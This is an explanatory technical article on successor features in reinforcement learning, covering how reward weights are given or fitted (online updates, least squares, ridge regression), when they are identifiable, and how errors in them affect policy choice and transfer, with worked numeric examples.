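# Learned versus given reward functions in successor-feature reinforcement learning: effects on transfer across tasks

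## What are successor features, and where does the reward enter?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. Most agents learn one task at a time and have to start again almost from scratch when the reward changes. Successor features let an agent avoid much of this relearning. For each behaviour it has learned, the agent stores a forecast of the behaviour's results, separate from how those results are valued. It then needs only a short list of numbers giving the value of those results in a new task to work out which learned behaviour suits that task best.

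A designer can supply the reward weights before the task begins, or the agent can estimate them from the rewards it receives while acting. A wrong estimate can lead the agent to pursue the wrong outcomes even when its predictions of future features are accurate.

### States, policies and values

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position in a building and which objects remain there. An action is a move the agent can make. After each action, the environment changes to a new state and produces a reward r. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each new state from a given state and action. A task is one reward function in a fixed environment, so different tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics.

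A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.60. The return is the sum of all discounted future rewards. The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that had the action values of the best possible policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

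Action values are quick to use but hard to revise. The survey *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) points out that a local change in the environment can alter values far away from it, because each value sums expected reward over a long stretch of the future. An agent with a full model of its environment avoids this problem because it can simulate the consequences of any plan under any reward, but the model is hard to learn and the simulation takes a lot of computation. Successor features are a compromise, easier to revise than action values when the reward changes and quicker to use than a full model.

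### Taking the reward out of the forecast

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the technique in the form now in general use; the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. It starts from an assumption about the reward for a single step from state s to state s′:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)ᵀw

Here φ is a vector of features that records what happened in the step. In one of the paper's test environments, every entry of φ but one is 1 if the agent has just landed on an object of a particular class and 0 otherwise. The remaining entry is for reaching the goal. The vector w holds one reward weight for each feature, and φᵀw is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Since φ stays the same across tasks, w identifies the task.

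The vector w is like a price list. Barreto and colleagues give the examples of a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods change, and an animal that values water or food differently as it becomes thirsty or hungry.

The assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features is restrictive only when one fixed set of features has to serve many tasks. For a single task, a designer could always make the reward itself the only feature and set its weight to 1.

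The rest follows from rewriting the definition of the action value. Number the coming steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let E stand for the expected value under a fixed policy π:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ᵀw + γφ₂ᵀw + γ²φ₃ᵀw + …]

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]ᵀw

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw

The second line substitutes the assumption about rewards. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step. The expected discounted sum of future features that remains is the vector ψ, called the policy's successor features. Each entry of ψ is the predicted amount of the corresponding feature that the agent will collect.

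The agent can learn ψ from experience because it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

The current forecast, ψ, equals the next step's features, φ, plus the discounted forecast from the state that follows. Ordinary action values obey the same equation with the reward, r, in place of φ, so the standard methods for learning values also work for ψ. After each step, the agent compares its forecast with what the step produced and adjusts it slightly to reduce the difference, updating all features at once.

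No reward appears in this equation, but old rewards still affect ψ indirectly. The forecast is for one particular policy, which the agent usually learned by pursuing an earlier task. If an agent has only ever chased orange objects, its forecasts cover what happens when it keeps chasing them.

Successor features go back to the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. The successor representation predicts discounted future visits to each state, and it is the special case of successor features in which every state has its own feature.

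### Reusing old policies

Suppose the agent has stored several policies, each with its own successor features ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, and now faces a new task with weights w. The value of policy i on the new task is ψᵢ(s, a)ᵀw, which takes one multiplication per feature and no new experience of the policy. The agent then acts by generalized policy improvement (GPI), choosing in each state the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

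π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)ᵀw

Barreto and colleagues proved that, when the values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. It can do strictly better than all of them when different policies are best in different states. Errors in ψ or w weaken the guarantee by an amount that the same paper bounds.

In a small example, an agent moves through rooms that contain orange objects, blue objects and a goal, which make up the three features. It has stored policy A, which mostly collects orange objects, and policy B, which mostly collects blue ones. The table shows each policy's successor features in the agent's current state, for the action that policy would take there. We assume that every other action scores lower. The last two columns show each policy's value on two different tasks.

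| Policy | Orange | Blue | Goal | Value with w = (0.5, 0.4, 1) | Value with w = (−0.5, 0.4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.22 |

On the first task, policy A is worth 2.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.80 and policy B is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.8 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.62, so the agent follows A. On the second task, orange objects carry a penalty. Only the weight on orange has changed. The forecasts are still as good as before, since A leads to the same objects at the same rate. The agent repeats the sum with the new weight and follows B. If it had stored only the value 1.80 for policy A, it could not have told how much of that value came from orange objects, and it would have needed new experience to evaluate A under the new reward.

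The agent makes this choice again in every state, so it can combine parts of old policies. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a commute in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, an article for general readers on DeepMind's website. The agent knows three routes to the office. One passes café A, another passes café B, and the third goes through a park to café A and then to café B. On a day when the agent puts weight −1.5 on distance and 1 each on coffee and food, the direct route past café A looks best from home. When the agent reaches café A, it compares the routes again, and now the rest of the park route, which passes café B, looks best. The agent therefore visits both cafés without going through the park, a route that none of its three policies would have taken. It could not have found this route under any weights if it had never learned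 a policy that led from café A to café B.

In their 2017 paper, Barreto and colleagues switched off GPI to test how much of the benefit comes from it and how much from keeping ψ and w separate. Without GPI, the agent carried a single set of successor features from one task to the next. It still started ahead of a method that reuses old policies without successor features, but the two eventually reached the same level of performance. With GPI, the agent stayed ahead of both. A new w is therefore most useful to an agent that has stored policies to apply it to.

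Newer systems replace the separate policies with one network that covers many policies. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) describe the usual construction, universal successor features, in which the network takes the weight vector w as an extra input and returns ψ(s, a, w), the successor features of the best policy for task w. The agent then picks the action that maximizes ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw. The reward weights now enter twice, once to select a policy and once to value its consequences, so an error in w affects both steps. Universal successor features are one basis for behaviour foundation models, agents that train in advance without any particular task's rewards and retrieve a suitable policy when someone specifies a task.

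All of this assumes that the dynamics stay the same. If only the reward changes, the agent needs only a new w. But if a door closes or a floor becomes slippery, the same policy leads to different features, so ψ is out of date and a new w cannot correct the prediction. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assumption of shared dynamics as one of the main limitations of the standard framework and adds a second weight vector to describe changes in the dynamics.

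### Where the weights come from

Barreto and colleagues define successful transfer in terms of the policy an agent follows on a new task once the reward weights w are available but before the agent has improved its policy there. Training on more earlier tasks should never make that policy worse. They add in a footnote that the agent can and will learn w in practice, and that they treat it as given to keep the criterion clear. The definition therefore doesn't cover the period before the agent has w.

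In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) varied the source of the weights. Their agents search four connected rooms for a goal and pick up orange or blue objects shaped like boxes or triangles. Five features record the colour and shape of each object collected and whether the agent has reached the goal. Each agent works through 300 tasks in sequence. In the version with linear rewards, the weights for colours and shapes are redrawn between −1 and 1 for each task, while the goal's weight stays at 1. They ran successor-feature agents under three conditions.

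When the reward is given, the agent receives the features φ and the true reward weights w before the task starts. It only has to estimate the successor features ψ, so any shortfall in performance must come from errors in those estimates or from the limited set of policies it has.

When the features are given and the reward is learned, the agent receives φ but has to estimate ŵ by fitting a linear model to the rewards it observes during the task. Nothing else differs from the condition with a given reward, so comparing performance in the two conditions shows how much the agent loses by having to learn the reward.

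When the agent learns both the features and the weights, it can make errors in describing events as well as in valuing them. In this experiment, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent collected transitions during the first 20 tasks. These were compressed into four or eight features, and weights were then fitted to those features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) avoids hand-made features in another way, by using the reward functions of earlier tasks as features for later ones.

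Many behaviour foundation models infer the task, as agents with a learned reward do, but they don't have to find the rewards themselves because they are given examples already labelled with rewards. In the common recipe, which Nakshbandi (2026) describes in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, the system learns its features and forecasts from data without rewards, then at test time computes the task vector by linear regression on a small set of reward-labelled examples. The method in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) also estimates its task vector from reward-labelled samples.

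The original 2017 paper contains all three conditions across two environments. The first is a four-room world with twelve objects in three classes, whose rewards change every 20,000 steps over a sequence of 250 tasks. At each change, the agent is told that a new task has begun, resets its weights to small random values and relearns them from the rewards it encounters. One version of this agent has exact features and another learns its own. The second environment is a simulated two-joint robot arm that has to reach one of twelve target positions, four used for training and eight for testing. The features are the negated distances from the tip of the arm to each target, and the environment supplies w as a vector with a 1 for the current target and 0 everywhere else. According to the supplement, the algorithm then omits the line that updates w.

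Barreto and colleagues reported strong transfer in both environments. Comparing the two results cannot show how much learning the weights hurts transfer, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The four-room agent used linear functions and trained on 250 tasks, while the robot-arm agent used neural networks, trained on four tasks, and was compared with a different baseline. No two agents in the paper differ only in whether they were given the weights or learned them.

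## How does an agent fit reward weights from experience?

Each step in a new task gives the agent one example of the reward function, made up of the features φ of what happened and the reward r. To fit the weights, the agent looks for a vector ŵ that makes φᵀŵ close to r across those examples. This is ordinary regression, and it is much easier than learning a policy because each example includes the right answer. Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, trained a robot to navigate small mazes. They point out that a new goal in the same maze can require as little as one simple regression and storing one extra weight vector. They caution that the successor features ψ also need adapting if the new goal changes the policy.

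The usual measure of fit is the squared error (r − φᵀŵ)², averaged over steps. For an agent that learns while it acts, Barreto and colleagues average over the steps that its own behaviour produces, so the situations it meets most often count most. The three common ways to reduce this error differ mainly in how much past experience the agent keeps.

### Correcting the weights after every step

The simplest method keeps only the current weights and corrects them after each step:

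w ← w + α(r − φᵀw)φ

The bracketed term is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the correction. The rule is gradient descent. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to w is −(r − φᵀw)φ, and the agent moves w a short way in the opposite direction. Because the correction is a multiple of φ, a weight changes only if its feature was present in that step.

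In the rooms with orange objects, blue objects and a goal, the features are one-hot, so at most one entry is 1 in any step and the rest are 0. Suppose orange objects are worth 0.5, the agent's weight for them starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.05. The first orange object produces an error of 0.5 and moves the weight to 0.025. The second produces an error of 0.475 and moves it to about 0.049. Each pickup removes 5 per cent of the remaining error, so 0.95ⁿ of the original error is left after n pickups, and the agent needs about 45 pickups to cut it to a tenth. Blue objects, goals and empty steps don't change the weight for orange objects.

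Barreto and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for the weights and reported the combination of settings with the highest average return. By the same arithmetic, those rates need about 230, 45 and 22 pickups, respectively. Objects in their environment reappear only when the agent reaches the goal, so if a class has four objects, 45 pickups take at least 12 episodes. Yet they report that the agent had a good approximation of the reward function only 200 steps into a new task. Partly learned weights can also be useful for choosing actions. If the weights start near zero and the agent has met every rewarding event equally often, the weights are roughly proportional to their true values, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which action scores highest.

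A larger α would be faster but less accurate when rewards are noisy, because a weight under a constant α keeps fluctuating. In the one-hot case, its variance levels off at α/(2 − α) times the noise variance, so α = 0.05 is about as good as averaging 39 pickups. A larger α can also make the rule unstable when features are large, because each update multiplies the error on that step by 1 − α‖φ‖², where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared features. If α‖φ‖² exceeds 2, the update overshoots and makes that error larger.

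Learning rates from different papers are not always comparable. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda take the gradient of the full squared error, which introduces a factor of 2, so a rate of 0.025 in their code moves a weight as far as 0.05 does in the rule above.

With d features, the online rule stores d numbers and needs about 2d multiplications per step. It suits an agent that must act from the first step and has no stored data. It also suits systems like the one built by Zhang and colleagues, in which a neural network learns the features alongside the weights, because totals computed from old features would go out of date.

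### Solving for the weights in one calculation

An agent with a stored set of steps and their rewards can skip the gradual approach. The squared error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives the batch least-squares formula:

ŵ = (Σφφᵀ)⁻¹ Σφr

Summed over all stored steps, the matrix Σφφᵀ records how often features occur, alone and together, and the vector Σφr records how much reward came with each feature. *Operator Deep Q-Learning* (Tang, Feng and Liu, 2022) gives this formula for recovering a successor-feature agent's weights from a fixed dataset.

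With one-hot features, the matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries count how many times each feature occurred. Each weight is therefore the average reward the agent received when that feature occurred. If rewards have no noise, a single orange object is enough to set the orange weight to exactly 0.5. The agent needs 45 pickups because of the online rule, not the problem itself.

For n stored steps and d features, building the matrix takes about nd² multiplications and solving for the weights takes on the order of d³. Both require little computation compared with training a policy. Obtaining reward labels can be more demanding. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, note that labelling states with rewards may need human supervision, and that judging success from a single image is difficult and resource-intensive when a system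 works from pixels.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that ordinary least squares is still the most common way for behaviour foundation models to infer a task vector. The method recovers the reward if some weight vector reproduces it exactly. Otherwise, they warn, the fit leans towards the majority of states, which may not be the ones with high rewards.

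### Keeping running totals

Ridge regression combines the accuracy of the batch formula with updates at every step. It adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the total squared error, where λ is a small positive number, and so prefers small weights when the data do not call for large ones. Rupf and colleagues use it for an agent that receives its rewards only by acting. The agent keeps one matrix and one vector:

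V = λI + Σφφᵀ

b = Σφr

ŵ = V⁻¹b

At the start, V is λI, where I is the identity matrix, and the weight estimate is zero. After each step, the agent adds φφᵀ to V and φr to b, and can then discard that step's data.

The λI term guarantees that V has an inverse. For any non-zero vector x, the product xᵀVx equals λ‖x‖² plus a sum of squares, so it is positive, and a matrix with that property is invertible. Without the λI term, the agent could not compute an estimate until its experience had covered every direction in feature space.

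Inverting V from scratch at every step would take about d³ operations. Rupf and colleagues avoid this by storing a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix R with RᵀR = V, which the agent can update in about d² operations. Zhang and colleagues used a network whose feature layer has 512 units. With that many features, the online rule would store 512 weights and ridge regression would store a matrix of 262,144 entries.

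In the one-hot example, the ridge estimate after n orange pickups is 0.5n/(n + λ). With λ = 1, the weight is 0.25 after one pickup and 0.45 after nine. The table compares the three methods for noise-free rewards, one-hot features and weights that start at zero.

| Method | What the agent stores | Order of work | Pickups to cut a weight's error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online rule, α = 0.05 | d weights | d per step | 45 |
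| Batch least squares | n labelled steps | nd² + d³, once | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | A d × d matrix and a vector | d² per step | 9 |

Ridge regression can also be read as Bayesian inference. Before seeing any data, the agent treats each weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. If the reward noise has variance 1, the agent's belief after seeing the data is a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance V⁻¹. V therefore measures how much the agent has learned in each direction of feature space, and Rupf and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty, V⁻¹, to decide which policy to try next.

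Ridge regression's long memory is a weakness if the reward changes without notice, because a reward from the previous task counts as much as one from a moment ago. Under the online rule, the influence of old rewards fades automatically. Rupf and colleagues describe a variant of ridge regression for changing rewards that gives old data less weight.

### How the fit works inside the learning loop

The four-room agent of Barreto and colleagues, called SFQL because it learns successor features with a form of Q-learning, uses the online rule. When a new task begins and the agent resets its weights to random values, it also creates a new set of successor features, copied from those of the previous task. It then repeats the following loop:

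1. It applies generalized policy improvement (GPI) with the current w and notes which stored policy, c, offers the highest value.
2. It takes the best action according to c, or a random action with probability 0.15.
3. It observes the features, the reward and the next state, and corrects w with the online rule.
4. It updates the current task's successor features with the Bellman equation.
5. If c belongs to an earlier task, it adjusts that policy's successor features too.

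When a new task begins, the agent keeps its forecasts because the environment works the same way, but it discards the weights because they describe the old reward. Barreto and colleagues chose this reset after finding that ordinary Q-learning did significantly better when it started each task with fresh parameters. They applied the same strategy to all their agents.

The agent uses w to choose an action before it has seen the reward for that action, so its first moves in every task follow random weights. Its choices then determine which rewards it sees. If the random start puts a slightly negative weight on blue objects that are worth collecting, the agent may avoid them, and the weight cannot change until it picks one up. The random actions in step 2 give it some chance of picking one up. An agent with a given reward does not have this problem.

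Step 5 needs the old weights to reconstruct the earlier policy, which the agent doesn't store as a list of actions. The policy's action in each state is the one with the highest value ψ_cᵀw_c, where ψ_c is the policy's successor features and w_c is the weights from its own task. If the agent used the current weights instead, ψ_c would gradually come to predict the results of a different policy. Updating ψ_c matters because GPI always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so if a policy's predictions were too optimistic, GPI would keep choosing that policy's actions until the predictions were corrected.

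The stored w_c is itself an estimate. If it was wrong, policy c was trained on a slightly wrong task, but ψ_c can still accurately predict what that policy does, and the agent can still reuse it.

Barreto and colleagues suggest two further uses for the fitted weights that they did not build into SFQL. An agent could save memory by storing new successor features only when the new weights are far enough from all the old ones. It could also detect a new task from a rise in its reward-prediction error, so it would not need a signal announcing the task.

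### When experience does not determine the weights

*Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features* (2022) argues that a few observed rewards should be enough to learn the true task vector. This holds only if the feature vectors at those steps span the feature space. Otherwise, many weight vectors fit the data equally well, so the true one is not identifiable.

Only six feature vectors can occur in Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's colour-and-shape environment: one for an empty step, one for reaching the goal, and one each for orange boxes, orange triangles, blue boxes and blue triangles. Every object has two active features, one for its colour and one for its shape, so the agent never sees the reward for a colour or a shape alone.

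Suppose the true weights are 0.9 for orange, −0.5 for blue, −0.3 for box and 0.1 for triangle, and the agent has so far met only orange boxes, worth 0.6, and blue triangles, worth −0.4. It can fit both rewards perfectly with weights of 0.3 each for orange and box and −0.2 each for blue and triangle. These are the minimum-norm weights, which have the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit. The online rule leads to them if it starts from zero, because each orange box changes the orange and box weights by the same amount. Ridge regression with a small λ gives nearly the same answer.

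| Object | Met so far | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange box | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue triangle | Yes | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Orange triangle | No | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Blue box | No | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The agent predicts the same small reward for the best and worst objects in the environment. Its prediction error is zero on everything it has encountered, so monitoring that error would not reveal the mistake.

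The weights that fit perfectly are 0.3 + a for orange, 0.3 − a for box, −0.2 + b for blue and −0.2 − b for triangle, where a and b can be any numbers. The predicted reward is then 0.1 + a − b for an orange triangle and 0.1 − a + b for a blue box. Either prediction can take any value, but the two always add up to 0.2. Seeing more orange boxes would not narrow down either prediction. Seeing a single orange triangle would determine both, because once the agent knows that it is worth 1.0, the blue box must be worth −0.8.

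An agent that uses ridge regression can detect the gap from the variance of its prediction for features φ, which is φᵀV⁻¹φ. With λ = 1 and noise of variance 1, the variance starts at 2 for every kind of object. After 20 orange boxes and 20 blue triangles, it is about 0.05 for an orange box. For an orange triangle it is still about 1.02, and it stays above 1 until the agent meets one of the missing kinds.

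Once the agent has met all four kinds of object many times, its predictions are all correct, but the weights are still not unique. Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so the two colour features have the same sum as the two shape features in every step. The agent can therefore subtract 0.15 from both colour weights and add 0.15 to both shape weights without changing any prediction. This turns the true weights into 0.75 for orange, −0.65 for blue, −0.15 for box and 0.25 for triangle, the minimum-norm solution for the full data. The batch formula cannot be used because Σφφᵀ has no inverse. Tang and colleagues recommend adding the ridge penalty in such cases.

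This second ambiguity is harmless for GPI as long as the forecasts are accurate. Successor features are discounted sums of ordinary features, so the equality also holds for them, and every policy collects the same discounted number of coloured objects as shaped ones. Moving 0.15 from the colour weights to the shape weights therefore changes the two halves of ψᵀw by opposite amounts, so every policy keeps its value and the agent acts as before.

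The shift between colour and shape weights stops being harmless when the colour and shape totals differ or when something depends on the weights themselves. If errors in the learned ψ make the totals differ, the shift no longer cancels, and a large shift magnifies the error. A new object with a shape but no colour would have the same effect. An agent that decides what to store by measuring the distance between weight vectors could treat identical tasks as different. A network that receives w as an input might return different policies for two vectors that describe the same reward. Reading the fitted weights as what the agent values would also be a mistake, because the data determine the difference between orange and blue, 1.4, but do not determine how much orange is worth by itself.

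### Replacing the weights with a small network

Some rewards cannot be written as a weighted sum of these features. Suppose orange boxes and blue triangles are each worth 1, and orange triangles and blue boxes are each worth −1. A linear reward model must give both pairs the same total, but the actual totals are 2 and −2. If the agent meets all four kinds of object equally often, the best least-squares fit predicts 0 for each.

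Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested rewards of this general type, in which each kind of object has its own randomly drawn value. No weights could express these rewards exactly, so in the condition with a given reward, they fitted a linear model before each task, using 10,000 rounds of gradient descent over the possible feature vectors. They then gave the successor-feature agent the fitted weights, which only approximated the reward.

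The agent that has to learn such rewards while acting uses a small neural network in place of the weights. The network predicts the reward from the five features, using one hidden layer of ten units. Each hidden unit outputs 0 when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged otherwise, which lets the network represent combinations such as "orange and box". If every unit has an adjustable offset, the network has 71 parameters, compared with five in the linear model. The agent starts with a new network for each task and trains it after every step on the same squared error.

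The network's output cannot be combined with ordinary successor features, because w can be moved outside the expectation only when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's agent instead forecasts how often each of the six possible feature vectors will occur, with later occurrences discounted. It multiplies each forecast by the network's predicted reward for that vector and adds the results.

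A network also lacks the closed-form solution and the matrix V that shows where the data are sparse. Its extra flexibility makes the identifiability problem worse. With a linear model, an agent that has met three of the four kinds of object can work out the reward for the fourth. If a network can assign the fourth kind any value, its prediction will depend on its random starting parameters and its training, so the agent has to find one of those objects to learn its reward.

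## How do errors in the fitted weights reach behaviour?

An agent can act perfectly despite large errors in its fitted weights ŵ, or pick the wrong policy because of small ones. The effect depends on how the agent uses ŵ to choose among its stored policies and to pick the next action when it trains new successor features. These choices also determine where the agent goes, and therefore which rewards it can use to improve ŵ.

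### Choosing among stored policies

Policies A and B from the rooms example are worth 1.80 and 1.62 under the true weights, w = (0.5, 0.4, 1) for orange objects, blue objects and the goal. Suppose the agent swaps the orange and blue weights, giving ŵ = (0.4, 0.5, 1). It then values A at 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.65 and B at 0.4 × 0.4 + 1.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.76, so it follows B. If it keeps to B, it loses 1.80 − 1.62 = 0.18 in true value. The table compares this estimate with four others.

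| Estimate ŵ | Largest error in a weight | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 1) | 0.10 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 1) | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.48 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 1.1) | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0.8, 2) | 1.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 0 |
| (0.15, 0.12, 1) | 0.35 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.18 |

Raising the orange weight and lowering the blue one by 0.1 only widens A's lead. Doubling every weight produces the largest error in the table, but it does not change the choice, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales both values equally. In the last row, the agent has learned the goal's weight fully but the other two only to 30 per cent of their true size. The three rewards are in the right order, but the goal now counts for too much relative to the objects. This favours B, which is slightly better at reaching the goal.

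Subtracting B's successor features from A's gives (1.6, −1.3, −0.1), and the dot product of this difference with w is A's lead, 0.18. An error in ŵ changes the choice only if it makes that lead negative. Lowering the orange weight by 0.12 is enough to do this, but the goal's weight would have to rise by more than 1.8. Both policies reach the goal about equally often, so an error in its weight changes their values by almost the same amount.

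The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. If no action's score is wrong by more than Λ, errors can change which action scores highest only where the gap is at most 2Λ, since one score can fall by Λ while the other rises by Λ. With ŵ = (0.5, 0.4, 1.1), the scores are wrong by at most 0.07. Twice that is 0.14, which is less than the gap of 0.18, so the agent still chooses the best action. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which the gap was central to how well agents performed when acting on approximate values. For a different learning method, Kolomeytsev (2026) proved in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* that the error from wrongly chosen actions shrinks faster than the score error, under a condition that limits how often small gaps occur.

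### How large the loss can be

Barreto and colleagues allowed for wrong values in the two theorems of their 2017 paper. Suppose that the agent's estimate of every stored policy's value is within ε of the truth for every state and action. Let Qᵢ be the true value of stored policy i on the new task and Q_π the true value of the policy that generalized policy improvement (GPI) produces. Theorem 1 states:

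Q_π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The penalty does not grow with the number of stored policies. Theorem 2 compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new task, whose value is Q*. It assumes that each stored policy j is optimal for an earlier task with weights wⱼ:

Q*(s, a) − Q_π(s, a) ≤ 2(φ_max minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)/(1 − γ)

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the true weights of the new task and those of the nearest old task. The term ε includes the error in ŵ and any error in ψ.

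To isolate the effect of ŵ, suppose that ψ is exact and let δ be the largest error in the predicted reward for any single step. A policy's estimated value is then wrong by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ). Using this as ε in Theorem 1 gives a loss of up to 2δ/(1 − γ)² relative to the best stored policy. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 40. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies between −20 and 20, so no loss can exceed 40 anyway and the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

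A much tighter bound follows from treating ŵ as the true weights of a nearby task. Neither the 2017 paper nor its 2018 successor sets out this argument for weight error, but it needs only results that they prove:

1. On the nearby task, the agent's values are exact. By Theorem 1 with ε = 0, its GPI policy does at least as well there as every stored policy.
2. The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues proves that the value of any fixed policy differs between two tasks by at most δ/(1 − γ). The GPI policy can therefore be worth that much less on the true task than on the nearby one.
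3. By the same result, the best stored policy can be worth up to δ/(1 − γ) more on the true task.

The loss is therefore at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example instead of 40. Theorem 1 gives a looser bound because it must cover value errors that follow no pattern, which could mislead the agent again at every step. Errors from ŵ are consistent from state to state, so the agent follows a sensible plan for slightly wrong reward weights. Errors in ψ need not be consistent, and if they shift the values on the nearby task by up to ε_ψ, they add up to 2ε_ψ/(1 − γ) to the loss.

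No smaller multiple of δ would bound the loss in every environment. For example, an agent might face a fork between two endless corridors, where each step is worth 0.599 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If it estimates these rewards as 0.549 and 0.55, each estimate is off by 0.05, and the agent takes the second corridor. It loses 0.099 per step, or 1.98 in total.

Losses this large require an error at every step, with opposite signs for the two options. In the rooms, the agent collects objects only occasionally, and some errors cancel. With γ = 0.95, the bound for the swapped weights is 4, but the actual loss is 0.18. For the doubled weights, the bound is 40 and the actual loss is zero. A worst-case bound depends only on the size of the largest error, so we can't use it to predict whether the agent will change its choice or how much reward it will typically lose if it does. Measuring typical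 losses requires experiments, such as Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's comparison of agents with given and learned weights.

The agent cannot calculate δ from its own data either, because δ includes steps it has never taken, such as picking up an orange triangle in the earlier colour-and-shape example.

Tu and colleagues bound the loss from following the best policy for the reconstructed reward instead of the best policy for the true one. The bound is the largest reward error, δ, multiplied by the difference in the two policies' discounted state visits. If both policies visit the same states equally often, the loss is zero however wrong the rewards are. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most 2/(1 − γ), and the worst-case bound is again 2δ/(1 − γ).

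They used this result to design BLS, which starts from the least-squares task vector and adjusts it to widen the margin between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. A penalty discourages moving far from the least-squares predictions. Least squares already has the smallest squared error, so the adjusted vector cannot fit the rewards better. But it produced better policies on 18 of 20 tasks with frequent rewards in one set of simulated control problems and on 42 of 45 in a set with a simulated humanoid. In one maze task, however, it lowered the success rate of a widely used kind of model from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent.

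### Training new successor features

The Bellman equation for successor features contains no reward, but an agent learning a new policy still needs ŵ to apply it. The training target for ψ(s, a) is φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state. The agent estimates the value of each action with ŵ and picks the action with the highest estimate as a′. In Barreto and colleagues' 2017 pseudocode, it compares all stored policies to find a′, while in the 2018 version it uses only the successor features it is currently learning. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's agent for non-linear rewards also picks a′ with its current reward function.

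If the fitted weights ŵ are wrong but steady, ψ can learn to predict accurately the features a policy will encounter, but that policy suits the wrong reward. If ŵ keeps changing, the training targets for ψ reflect different policies at different times, and ψ may end up as a mixture that matches none of them. Such errors in ψ can harm performance more than a consistent error in ŵ.

In the four-room experiment, the fitted weights took about 1 per cent of each task to settle. Later updates replace the effect of early ones in states that the agent visits often, but the effect lasts longer in states that it rarely visits.

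When the agent reuses a stored policy in a later task, it updates ψ_c using ŵ_c, the weight estimate it kept from the original task. These updates make ψ_c more accurate for the policy that suits ŵ_c, but they cannot move it towards the policy that suited the original task, because the agent no longer receives that task's rewards. The agent's library can therefore contain accurate successor features for policies that suit rewards no task ever had.

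Such policies can still be useful. Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies, whatever rewards the agent used to learn them. In Theorem 2, the distance from the new task to a policy that is optimal for ŵⱼ is ‖w − ŵⱼ‖ instead of ‖w − wⱼ‖. Barreto and colleagues drew the reward for each class of object at random between −1 and 1, so a policy for slightly wrong weights would be about as likely to help with a future task as the intended one.

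Errors that all go in the same direction do more harm. Barreto and colleagues (2018) describe a case in which every training task has only negative rewards for objects. Standing still is then optimal in all of them, so the library contains no good policy for GPI to use on a later task with positive rewards, even though the features can express those rewards perfectly. An agent that badly underestimated the rewards in each of its training tasks could build a similar library even if those tasks had positive rewards.

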